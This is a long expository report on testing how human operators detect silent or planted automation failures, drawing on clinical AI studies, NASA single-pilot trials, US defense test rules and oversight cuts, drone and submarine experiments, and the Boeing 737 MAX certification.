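Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Performance could fall by more than 100 percent because the researchers measured it by how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Suppose unaided nurses give emergencies an average concern of 7 and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. If the gap widens to 4.8, they have improved by 60 percent, and if it shrinks to zero, they are 100 percent worse. If they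 rate the emergencies 0.6 points lower than the other patients, they are 120 percent worse, and a hospital that followed their ratings would attend to less urgent patients first.

Nurses without AI easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, so the two appeared to have complementary strengths. Together they lost that advantage because the misleading prediction overrode what the nurses would otherwise have seen. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

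Further analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell a right prediction from a wrong one. The researchers don't think participants were lazy or had handed the decision over. If participants couldn't tell the difference, telling them to "check the AI" would achieve little, and the display would have to give them a way to check. The researchers also warn against averaging over good and bad predictions, which can hide failures much as an average hides the collapse of version B.

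How far these results apply to a military crew is uncertain. Nearly all the participants were students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people from misleading predictions. Participants judged records on a screen and couldn't walk over to the patient or ask a colleague. The headline figures come from the extremes of the algorithm's performance, so they don't describe an ordinary shift. The misleading predictions came within a series of ten cases, not after months of accurate ones, so the study could well understate the harm they do, since people tend to rely more on an algorithm with a long good record.

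### What a second pilot adds

Testers can also measure what people contribute by removing some of them. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration did this with 36 airline pilots, paired into 18 crews, in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The pilots flew repeatedly from Denver to Albuquerque over two days, and the researchers introduced six kinds of failure. Some gave no alert at first, and some also disabled the autopilot. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, covers a leak in one of the three hydraulic systems. Lights indicated the failure, and the autopilot disconnected if it depended on the failed system, although a second autopilot still worked.

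In six crews, both pilots were working. In six others, the first officer flew while the captain rested in the left seat, with sight and sound blocked, and could return to duty two minutes after the alert. In the remaining six runs, one pilot flew alone throughout.

All 18 runs ended in a safe landing at Albuquerque, so the three arrangements differed only in the stages before landing. Two-pilot crews took 0.9 minutes on average to start the correct checklist, while the other two groups took around three minutes. Most of the delay for crews with a resting captain came from the compulsory two-minute wait. Lone pilots had to fly by hand at first while finding the right page. Once pilots had started the checklist, the three groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to finish it.

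No two-pilot crew missed a checklist item. One crew with a resting captain missed two, and two lone pilots missed one each. These numbers are weak evidence by themselves. If the three runs with omissions had fallen at random among the 18, the chance that none would belong to the two-pilot group is

$$\frac{\binom{12}{3}}{\binom{18}{3}} = \frac{220}{816} \approx 0.27$$

Two pilots flying alone also lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One accidentally descended almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds while setting up a holding pattern. The other was working through the checklist when the automation closed the throttles at the planned point and the aircraft began to descend. He was neither actively steering nor using an autopilot, and the aircraft lost 12,000 feet in nearly ten minutes before he engaged the autopilot that worked. Air traffic control had already cleared him to descend, so he broke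 no rule, but he hadn't expected the descent.

Lone pilots gave the flight's safety a median rating of 5, where 7 is completely unacceptable, while pilots with a colleague found it acceptable. Lone pilots also rated their workload higher, at an average of 53 out of 100 against 29 and 35 in the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kramer and colleagues conclude that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a significant redesign of the automation. For this failure, the evidence for that conclusion is mainly the slow start, the safety ratings and the two descents, and it applies to a cockpit that Boeing designed for two people. The trial provides little evidence about how well pilots notice failures, because the leak was obvious and the pilots met several planted failures over the two days.

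### Finding the cause of a miss

When a crew misses a failure, the developer may blame the training and the trainers may blame the display. The stage at which the response broke down narrows the field. A crew that never saw the cue may have had a poor display or too much to do, whereas one that saw it and misread it may have lacked knowledge. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, advises testers to examine the abilities of both the human and the machine, since either may underlie a failure of teamwork. But these are only leads. To establish a cause, testers have to change one thing, plant the same failure for fresh crews, and see whether fewer of them miss it. In the valley trial, they might try four changes:

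| Change | Suspect if misses fall sharply |
|---|---|
| The map puts a red cross over old positions | Display |
| Crews learn how the link can fail | Training |
| Each crew supervises two aircraft instead of four | Workload |
| Crews plot positions themselves from the video | Reliance on the automated map |

The second change creates a problem because teaching crews about a failure also leads them to expect it. Testers can reduce this problem by teaching the failure weeks earlier, among twenty others, so that crews know about it but have no particular reason to expect it during the trial.

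Sometimes there is no single answer to how much each factor contributed to the misses. Suppose 60 percent of crews miss the failure with the old display and four aircraft. Switching to the new display lowers that to 20 percent, as does reducing the number of aircraft to two, and making both changes lowers it to 15 percent. Each change alone removes 40 percentage points but both together remove only 45, so the separate effects add up to more than the whole improvement. Most of the misses happen when a faint cue is combined with a busy operator, so fixing either one helps nearly as much as fixing both.

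The lone pilot who descended by accident is a real example of this. He meant to hold his altitude but had engaged a different mode, so the aircraft began to descend when he slowed it down. During the flight he blamed the wrong setting, and he only worked out what had happened afterwards. A clearer mode display might have prevented the descent, as might a second pilot, a lower workload at the time, more practice with that mode, or automation that didn't turn a change of speed into a descent. An investigator could defend naming the lack of any one of these as the cause.

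The testers in the valley can still answer the narrower question of which display leads to fewer misses when each crew supervises four aircraft. That answer is more useful if the unit will have to work at that load whatever the trial finds. At that load, the new display cuts misses from 60 percent to 20 percent.

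## Military trials and test rules

The rules for testing partly determine whether the army in the valley trial plants a failure. The most relevant is US Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024 and tells the armed services how to run operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024). Test agencies must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope". They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it before it affects the mission.

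Testers also have to combine the live system with simulation so they can safely explore failure states and degraded performance. Each programme's test strategy must include simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions" and a plan for evaluating the human-machine team.

It is hard to test how operators react to unexpected behaviour without planting some. If the vehicle-marking software misbehaves about once in 200 flying hours and a trial lasts 40 hours, the chance that it misbehaves at least once during the trial is

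$$1 - e^{-40/200} \approx 0.18$$

In four out of five trials, the operators would have nothing to recognise. A test agency could instead ask operators what they would do, which the manual doesn't prohibit. But the answers would measure knowledge, as they did when Sarter and Woods questioned their 737 pilots.

The manual does not specify whether operators may know that a failure is coming, how many failures a trial can include, or whether analysts should separate the first from the rest. Testers could announce a failure, inject it eight times, report the average and still comply. The lack of a rule against warning operators is odd, because the manual requires test agencies to keep an independent set of test data from the software's developers, so that testing shows how the software performs on new data. Operators can also prepare for a planted event if they know about it.

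The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, such as pictures with the vehicles marked. DoD excluded reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", and says it will update the text when test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore does not cover a program that learned to fly by trial and error or a language model that drafts battle plans. Operators may find it especially hard to predict how such systems will fail, which makes them some of the strongest candidates for tests with planted events.

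DoD does not seem to have amended or replaced the manual. In July 2026, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) still listed it on the *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* page as one of the five manuals under Instruction 5000.98. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by the Pentagon's acquisition university (DAU) has entries up to April 2026 and shows no change to that instruction since December 2024.

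### Two guidebooks and a human-systems framework

DoD has also published non-binding guidance. In April 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a framework for testing how well people can work with AI. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) summarises the framework's 13 concepts and recommends an action for each. Five of the concepts are relevant to planted events.

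| Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what users know about the system's limits |
| Interpretability | Measure whether users understand the information during realistic spikes in workload |
| Workload | Measure it in off-nominal as well as nominal conditions, within safety limits |
| Emergence | Set aside resources for free play and follow up any unexpected behaviour |
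| Training quality | Assess it on representative service members |

Operators need boundary awareness, or knowledge of the conditions in which the automation fails, but it is not enough. A drone operator may know that the software fails in thick dust and still not notice when the dust becomes too thick. If testers only question the operator, they will record good boundary awareness. They would learn more if they then flew the drone into dust without telling the operator.

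In discussing training quality, CDAO warns against using engineers, contractors or "golden" (unusually capable or specially prepared) crews. The warning applies at least as strongly when failures are planted. A contractor's crew that helped to debug the map has probably seen it freeze many times, so it expects a freeze far more than an ordinary crew would. Such crews are better used in rehearsals.

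Unlike a script, free play might produce failures that nobody thought to plant. But it leaves the event to chance, as the Navy's trainers objected, so each crew may face a different one. CDAO also says testers have no ready-made measurements for emergence.

The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers ways to find failures more thoroughly, including failure path testing and boundary searches. In the section on AI models, the Department of Defense advises testers to write off-nominal test cases with unexpected inputs, sensor failures and hostile attacks. In the section on human teams, it advises them to test whether a system supervised by a person detects anomalies and alerts that person, and whether the person responds well.

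One group of testers degrades the sensor and scores the software, while another triggers an alert and scores the operator. With the work divided this way, neither group measures how often operators overlook silent failures, which the software does not report. According to the guidebook, DoD's models and measures for human-autonomy teams are not yet comprehensive or mature.

The February guidebook is the better starting point for a human-in-the-loop trial because CDAO's actions concern real users in realistic conditions. Testers can take candidate failures from the September guidebook. But neither CDAO's 13 actions nor the September advice on AI models and human teams includes using unannounced events, limiting their number or analyzing first failures separately, so testers have to take those practices from the civil research.

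British and NATO documents are more general. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for testing within well-defined uses and for people to be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, deals mainly with responsibilities and assurance across a system's life rather than trial design. NATO's principle on disengagement gives testers a reason to plant silent failures, because operators won't disengage a system that seems to be working.

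### A smaller test office

A rule has little effect if nobody checks test plans against it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office also wrote Manual 5000.101, is responsible for checking the plans of the largest US programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop any function that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant functions.

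The test office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order and 30 after it, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows a partial recovery to a total of 45 posts by January 2026. Meanwhile, the test office cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per post therefore rose from about two to nearly four. This comparison is rough because GAO's breakdown by unit adds up to only 89 posts for May 2025, so it seems to leave some out.

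Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Planted events are easy to overlook under such conditions. A specialist in uncrewed aircraft might ask why every failure in a test plan sets off an alarm, while an officer new to the field might be satisfied that the plan contains failures at all. This is an inference, and GAO's figures do not show that trials now contain fewer planted events.

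The order also ended the Institute for Defense Analyses' support for the office. The institute manages DoD's raw test data, and staff told GAO that they had no access to its central store for about two months. Lasting gaps in access would make it harder to pool first failures from several small trials.

Many newer programmes are outside the office's oversight. A "middle tier" programme skips some of the usual steps so that troops get equipment sooner. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 it had 15 of roughly 110 on its list. The letter from Congress quotes GAO's concern that the services may be using such routes to avoid operational testing.

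Some of this may change. Congress has required DoD to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and GAO (2026) said in June 2026 that the office was analysing its workforce and workload. In December 2025, GAO had made 13 recommendations on test policy, including that testers help to plan programmes early and that users give feedback throughout. DoD fully agreed with seven, but according to the letter it had acted on none by August 2026. Early involvement matters for planted events because software that can corrupt a map's data at a chosen moment is much easier to build in from the start than to add later.

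### Simulated drone teams with a synthetic pilot

Few published military experiments come close to what the civil research recommends. Two that do are the Naval Research Laboratory's study of near-perfect automation and the Army's work on target cueing. A third is the military-funded research on simulated drone crews that Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, David Grimm and their colleagues at Arizona State University have done for many years. They use the same task as Johnson and colleagues, with a navigator, a photographer and a pilot.

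In an early experiment, ten teams flew with a computer pilot, ten with another novice as pilot, and ten with a trained experimenter. The computer pilot was a model developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The researchers planted obstacles that a team could overcome only by passing information between its members. Teams with the computer pilot scored about as well over a whole mission as the all-novice teams, but processed individual targets less efficiently. Teams with the trained experimenter did best.

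The synthetic pilot seldom offered information unless asked. This slows a nominal mission, and it could do more harm when something goes wrong, because the team may not hear about an odd reading that a human pilot might have mentioned unprompted. Testers who check only replies to questions would miss this weakness, so they should also count how often each team member volunteers useful information.

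The group later injected failures on a larger scale. About 20 teams flew ten 40-minute missions with a hidden experimenter playing the synthetic pilot. In an automation failure, a display gave a participant bad information or none. In an autonomy failure, the synthetic pilot behaved incorrectly, for instance by acting on the wrong information. In the last mission, the researchers simulated a cyber attack that made the synthetic pilot work against the team.

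These failures test different habits, and a crew that checks its instruments carefully may never think to check what a teammate says. A navigator may catch a faulty display by comparing it with another one, but has to catch a pilot's incorrect report by comparing it with what the aircraft does.

Keeping the cyber attack for the last mission resembles a final-trial design, but the teams had already met many failures and were on the alert. A drone crew that had flown for months without trouble might not have considered an attack. Most participants were students, and the researchers designed the experiments to study how teams coordinate and recover, so the results do not provide a miss rate for military crews.

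### Submarine tracks and late failures

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have come closer to isolating how people respond to a first automation failure. In their simulations of a submarine control room, participants track the positions and headings of nearby vessels, classify each one, mark when it comes closest and decide when to dive. An automated aid does part of this work, then fails late in the session, after participants have had time to rely on it.

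In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020), Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues compared an aid that gathered and organised information with one that recommended decisions. Near the end, the aid either disappeared or began to give wrong advice. Participants who received recommendations performed better and had less work while the aid functioned. When the aid failed, they returned to manual work about as well as participants with the simpler aid.

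This seems to contradict the review by Onnasch and colleagues, in which people usually coped worse with a failure when the automation did more. A second experiment by the same group suggests that the harm begins when the automation acts by itself instead of only making recommendations. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) compared an aid that recommended how to classify vessels with one that classified them itself. Late in the task, the aid recommended or carried out wrong classifications. People whose aid acted by itself were less likely to detect the failure than people who received recommendations. Just after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had never had an aid.

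Participants who have to act on each recommendation at least look at the vessel it concerns, but when the aid acts on its own, nothing directs their attention to a wrong classification. If this explanation is right, testers should expect the highest miss rates with automation that acts on its own, and should test silent failures in that kind of automation first.

The submarine experiments are a limited guide to military practice for two reasons. The participants were undergraduates who had practised briefly, whereas submariners train for years and work beside others who may catch a mistake. The participants could also check the aid against the raw data, which stayed on the screen. If the system on a real submarine hides the raw data, its operators could do worse than the students.

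### One operator, several aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) ran a study, connected with the Air Force Research Laboratory, on how many simulated drones one person can supervise while searching for targets. Twelve participants handled one, two and four drones manually, with a decision aid that acted only after they agreed, and with one that acted unless they objected. For half the participants, the aid was always right. For the others, the researchers injected errors so that it was right 95 percent of the time. None of the participants knew which group they were in.

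The aid that waited for consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and the aid that acted by default. This fits the submarine results, although the tasks and measures differed.

The study is a weaker test of surprise. Users of an aid that is right only 95 percent of the time soon learn that it can err, and only six participants could provide data on a first failure. If three of the six had missed it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would have run from about 12 to 88 percent. Keeping the aid's reliability secret was sensible and requires no extra resources, and a larger trial could combine it with a single late error.

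### Uncrewed wingmen, battle managers and AI pilots

The US Air Force is now testing automation that needs this kind of evidence. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters, whose pilots will direct them while flying their own aircraft. The programme moved quickly in autumn 2026:

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September | FQ-42A jets fly alongside Air Force fighters | Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* |
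| September | The Air Force announces the jets' first large exercise, Emerald Flag | Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* |
| October | An F-22 pilot controls an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time | Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* |
| November | Several of the jets fly in formation and practise long-range air combat, using Shield AI's Hivemind software | Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* |

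Public accounts of these flights mostly report firsts. There seems to be no public figure for how often fighter pilots directing an uncrewed wingman missed a failure that testers had planted. The Air Force may have such results and keep them secret, with good reason, since an enemy would want to know which failures pilots overlook. The lack of published numbers is therefore weak evidence about what testers do.

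It is also early for such trials. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that the Air Force's developmental tests focus on flight safety, while operational tests cover tactics and ways of operating. The best time to make a new automated wingman fail silently is after pilots have flown enough uneventful missions to stop watching it closely, because in their first hour with it they have had no chance to come to rely on it.

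An unplanned failure occurred in April 2026, when a YFQ-42 crashed. The manufacturer's president blamed a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Such an accident can reveal a fault in the autopilot, but it can't show how often a fighter pilot would notice a similar fault while busy with an opponent. Testers could reproduce the fault in a simulator with different pilots, and in a milder form that leaves them time to respond.

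Trials of battle-management aids have also compared people with machines. In the Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025, software proposed courses of action for air battles. By the Air Force's account of the third experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid, compared with 48 percent for people working alone, who took around 19 minutes. A trial with planted errors would also measure how many of the tool's bad options, about three in every hundred, a hurried battle manager would approve. If the manager approved nearly all of them, the commander would want a way to check the options, even though the tool outperforms people.

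In 2023 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. The trials provided good evidence of how well the AI flies but little evidence of how well people supervise it, because the safety pilots had little else to do and knew they were in an experiment.

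Public information about such tests is shrinking. According to the letter from Congress, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the end of the public reports. The annual reports rarely gave enough detail for a researcher to recalculate a miss rate, but they showed outsiders which systems had struggled in realistic tests.

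### The pressures against planting surprises

Test ranges are expensive and scarce. DOT&E has reported gaps in the open-air ranges that testers need for long-range, networked weapons, and DoD's February guidebook lists time, money, staff and infrastructure among the limits on realistic tests of AI. A range manager may reasonably question using limited flight time for a run that testers plan to disrupt.

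The cost is smaller than it looks when the event replaces the last nominal run. A crew that flies 20 runs then supplies 19 nominal ones, and if the runs are independent, the uncertainty in the crew's nominal average grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{20/19} \approx 1.03$$

The only run that shows how the crew handles a failure is well worth three percent more uncertainty. Testers can also do most of the testing in simulators, as Manual 5000.101 encourages, and use the range for one or two events that depend on real weather, radio links or fatigue.

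Frequent software updates are a more serious problem. According to the February guidebook, AI systems need more testing because their behaviour keeps changing. A programme that releases an update every month and tests each one with 16 unsuspecting crews needs 192 crews a year, more than any small force has. Testers can reduce that number by repeating the human trial only when an update changes what operators see or how the software fails, and checking the other updates automatically. Even then, each change makes earlier results less reliable.

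Safety officers have the strongest grounds for refusing an event. A false position on a live map could put a drone in the path of a helicopter, and a crew struggling with a planted failure may also face a real one. A safety pilot with the true data, as in the live version of the valley trial, solves these problems only if the handover to that pilot is safe.

The September guidebook from the Department of Defense describes a hazard analysis by Bowers and Thomas (2023), done before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already passed the mandatory safety reviews, but the analysts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between people and the automation were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have done so. Testers should do a similar analysis before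 they inject off-nominal events into a live trial. The analysis will also supply good events for the simulator, since a crew could easily misunderstand an ambiguous handover.

Having few crews limits what testers can measure, but it is a poor reason to plant nothing. If the true miss rate for a failure is 30 percent, the chance that at least one of eight crews misses it is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

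Eight crews are far too few to estimate how often crews miss an off-nominal event. If misses are common, a trial of that size will very probably still show that the problem exists, and a debriefing may show why. But if the miss rate is 10 percent, the chance of seeing at least one miss among eight crews is only 57 percent, so a small trial without misses should give little reassurance.

Tight schedules can make off-nominal events hard to include. An event may last ten minutes, but writing it, building the trigger and rehearsing it can take weeks. A programme that brings testers in early can do this while engineers finish the software. One that brings them in a month before the trial probably can't, and should use a simple event, such as stopping a data feed, instead of an elaborate scenario that nobody has rehearsed. The larger risk to the schedule is that crews may miss the failure and the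 display may need changing. The display's weakness would cause that delay, and leaving out the event would only postpone it.

The least technical obstacle is that programmes want a clean demonstration. A manager whose next budget depends on a successful flight has little to gain from deliberately freezing the operator's map while visiting generals watch. Managers have some reason to worry, because critics may quote the miss rate from a deliberately difficult event as if it described every mission, and a rival programme that injected no such events will look better.

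Testers can meet part of this concern by keeping the demonstration and the evaluation apart. Visitors see a nominal flight, which everyone calls a demonstration. Before the evaluation, the manager and the testers agree in writing on what will follow from each result. For example, if more than three of 16 crews fail to notice that a position is old, the map gets a warning and the programme continues. A poor result then leads to a repair the manager has already accepted, so nobody has to decide under pressure how serious it is.

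A written agreement doesn't help if a manager refuses to test at all. Testers then need an authority outside the programme, which can itself meet opposition. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that Hegseth's cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, were partly a response to its plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. The official explanation was efficiency.

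A clearer rule would make the testers' position depend less on who runs the office. DoD could require at least one unannounced failure for each crew in an operational test of a system that people supervise, unless the testers explain in writing why it would be unsafe or uninformative. It could also require testers to report first failures separately. DoD plans to revise Manual 5000.101 to cover generative AI and reinforcement learning, and could add both requirements then.

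## What planted events show about real operations

Suppose that in the valley trial, five of 16 crews fail to notice that aircraft 3's position is out of date. To conclude that crews in service would miss the same failure about as often, the army has to accept five premises:

1. The planted failure resembles failures that will occur in service.
2. The crews in the trial expected it no more than crews in service would.
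3. Those crews resemble the ones that will use the map.
4. There were enough crews to estimate a rate.
5. People behave in the trial as they would on a real mission.

The number of crews is the easiest premise to check. Five misses in 16 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 11 to 59 percent, so the army can either accept that range or test more crews. The other premises require judgement, and the most serious objections are about which failure was chosen and what the crews expected.

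### Failures that nobody imagined

Testers can plant only failures that someone has thought of, so a crew that copes with many familiar faults may still be unable to handle one that the designers overlooked.

Foyle and Hooey's method uses one planted event to represent every problem that involves the same mental habit. This generalization is more convincing for noticing problems than for diagnosing them, because a crew may notice two such faults but understand only one.

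Testers can also estimate how much they have overlooked. Suppose two teams separately list possible failures, one naming 30 and the other 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If the teams think independently, its 24 failures are probably about 60 percent of the total:

$$24 / 0.6 = 40$$

Together the teams have listed 36, which leaves about four that neither thought of. If the teams share training and blind spots, they have missed more than that. Wickens and colleagues, in their review of pilot-error models, describe a test with this weakness. Students using a method called SHERPA predicted about 75 percent of the errors that expert pilots predicted for an automatic landing. Both lists were predictions, so we can learn little from their agreement about real errors that neither group foresaw.

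A better remedy is to plant the cause of a failure instead of its expected symptoms. If testers corrupt a sensor's data and leave everything else running, the system will produce the alarms and side effects that would occur in service, including any that nobody has listed. This requires a simulator that faithfully reproduces the links between systems. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what testers can miss when they plant only a symptom.

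### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor falsely showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. Boeing had designed software called MCAS to respond to such readings by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down.

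Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes how pilots assessed this hazard in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the instruments showed the nose dropping.

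Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act at once. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

Boeing's testers did not simulate the false sensor reading. In service, that reading also set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and it set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The shaking began around take-off, before MCAS first activated, so the crews were already dealing with several other symptoms when the one Boeing had tested appeared.

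The Lion Air crew countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and apparently used them. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in cutout, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Four months earlier, the FAA had described this failure in an emergency directive and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout.

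Working from preliminary accident reports, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It acknowledged that design, training and experience also affect how pilots respond. Boeing's test left out the other alerts, so it could not have revealed that they delayed or confused pilots. A test that included them might not have changed the design.

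The alarm Koos planted before Apollo 11 also reproduced a symptom without its cause, but controllers found little else wrong during the real landing. The 737 MAX crews, by contrast, faced other problems besides the stabiliser's movement.

### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing, and then the makers of other airliners, to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming pilots would respond correctly. It asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop better methods for checking such assumptions and write those methods into its rules. The remaining two were for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear at once.

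Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) already told evaluators to assess alerts "in isolation and combination". That advice concerned tests of the alerting system, whereas Boeing was testing the response to a moving stabiliser.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), the act requires the FAA to give human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, a larger role in its rules and procedures.

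The FAA's general rule on safety assessments, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), followed in August. It mainly tightens the treatment of latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur, and makes the criteria consistent across an aircraft's systems. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, but they date from 1999, 2002 and 2014. The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, does include a section on justifying assumptions.

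Guidance on pilots' reaction times has taken longer. The FAA aimed to revise it by the end of 2025, more than six years after the NTSB's request, as Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The manufacturers' association GAMA (2023) reviewed the human-factors recommendations that followed the accidents and made 15 of its own, on topics including response times and the choice of representative pilots. It then published a method for predicting crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024).

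According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*, starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, newly built MAX aircraft will need an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings. These changes should make a repeat of the two MAX accidents less likely, but they don't help testers find other combinations of alerts that confuse crews.

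### Months of flawless service

The second serious objection is that no trial can reproduce the trust that builds up over months. If the runs in the valley trial last half an hour, a crew has relied on the map for nine and a half hours when it fails. An operational crew flying 20 hours a week would have relied on it for 520 hours after six months. The single-failure experiments by Molloy and Parasuraman and by the Naval Research Laboratory lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Nobody knows whether the miss rate levels off after ten hours or keeps rising for a year.

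Testers often argue that the rate in the trial is a minimum, because people check less after longer service, and that 31 percent is already bad enough to justify a better display. This is plausible but not certain, because long service also teaches operators what normal behaviour looks like. In Jamieson and Skraaning's study, experienced nuclear operators did not show the expected harm from more automation.

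A more direct solution is to recruit crews who have used the system for different lengths of time. If crews with 10, 100 and 500 hours miss the same failure 20, 30 and 32 percent of the time, the miss rate is probably leveling off, although testers would need large groups to establish that. For a system already in service, testers could put the failure into a unit's routine simulator training without notice. A new system has no experienced crews, so testers should run a second trial a year after the first.

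Records from real operations can also help. Cardosi and colleagues recommend exploring whether the FAA could collect anonymous data on pilots' performance after it approves a design. But such records can mislead. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, had planned to use air traffic controllers' responses to conflict alerts at five centres. The records showed whether controllers had acted on an alert but not whether they had noticed it, and the researchers found that nearly all the apparent misses were probably alerts that controllers had seen and judged to be false.

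### Crews and behaviour in the simulator

Test participants are often more skilled than average. At the time of the 737 MAX recommendations, manufacturers relied on test pilots to judge how ordinary crews would react. Claims Journal (2019) suggested that the FAA might instead use randomly selected pilots from around the world. Armed forces could similarly draw crews at random from a unit's roster, which would also avoid volunteer bias. This is easier than correcting for a crew's skill afterwards, since nobody knows how large the correction should be.

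Even representative crews may behave differently when a mistake cannot hurt them. Gore and colleagues cite Newman and Anderson's 1994 comparison of simulators with real flight. When a head-up display did not line up with the real world, pilots in simulators tended to ignore the display and fly by the outside scene, while pilots in real aircraft tended to fly by the display and ignore the outside scene. Yet pilots in flight seemed to spot other aircraft earlier than pilots in simulators, who failed to notice intruders. Testers using a simulator could therefore underestimate how much crews rely on a faulty display and overestimate how often they miss traffic, so they can't apply one general correction.

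Comparisons between designs probably carry over better than absolute figures. If a new map cuts misses from 60 to 20 percent in the simulator, the army can be fairly confident that the map is better, but much less confident that crews in the field will miss 20 percent. Exact response times carry over even less well because, according to Cardosi and colleagues, the more specific a finding is, the less it generalises. The head-up display results suggest that even comparisons may not carry over, because realism affected how pilots used one particular display. A few live runs with each design would show whether crews use it as they did in the simulator.

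### Predicting misses with a model

Researchers can also estimate miss rates without any crews. N-SEEV, the model of attention that Wickens and colleagues fitted to their pooled civil data, simulates where a pilot looks. The N stands for noticing and the other letters for four influences on the eye:

- Salience is how strongly something stands out.
- Effort is the cost of moving the eyes or head to it.
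- Expectancy is how often something changes there.
- Value is the importance of the tasks that the information serves.

The analyst divides the cockpit into areas, such as the attitude display and the view outside, and scores each for expectancy and value. The simulated eye is more likely to move to areas with higher total scores. In one simulated approach, the eye spent 25 percent of its time on the attitude display, which scored 1.4, and 12 percent on the outside view, which scored 0.7. Viewing time matched the scores less closely for some other instruments.

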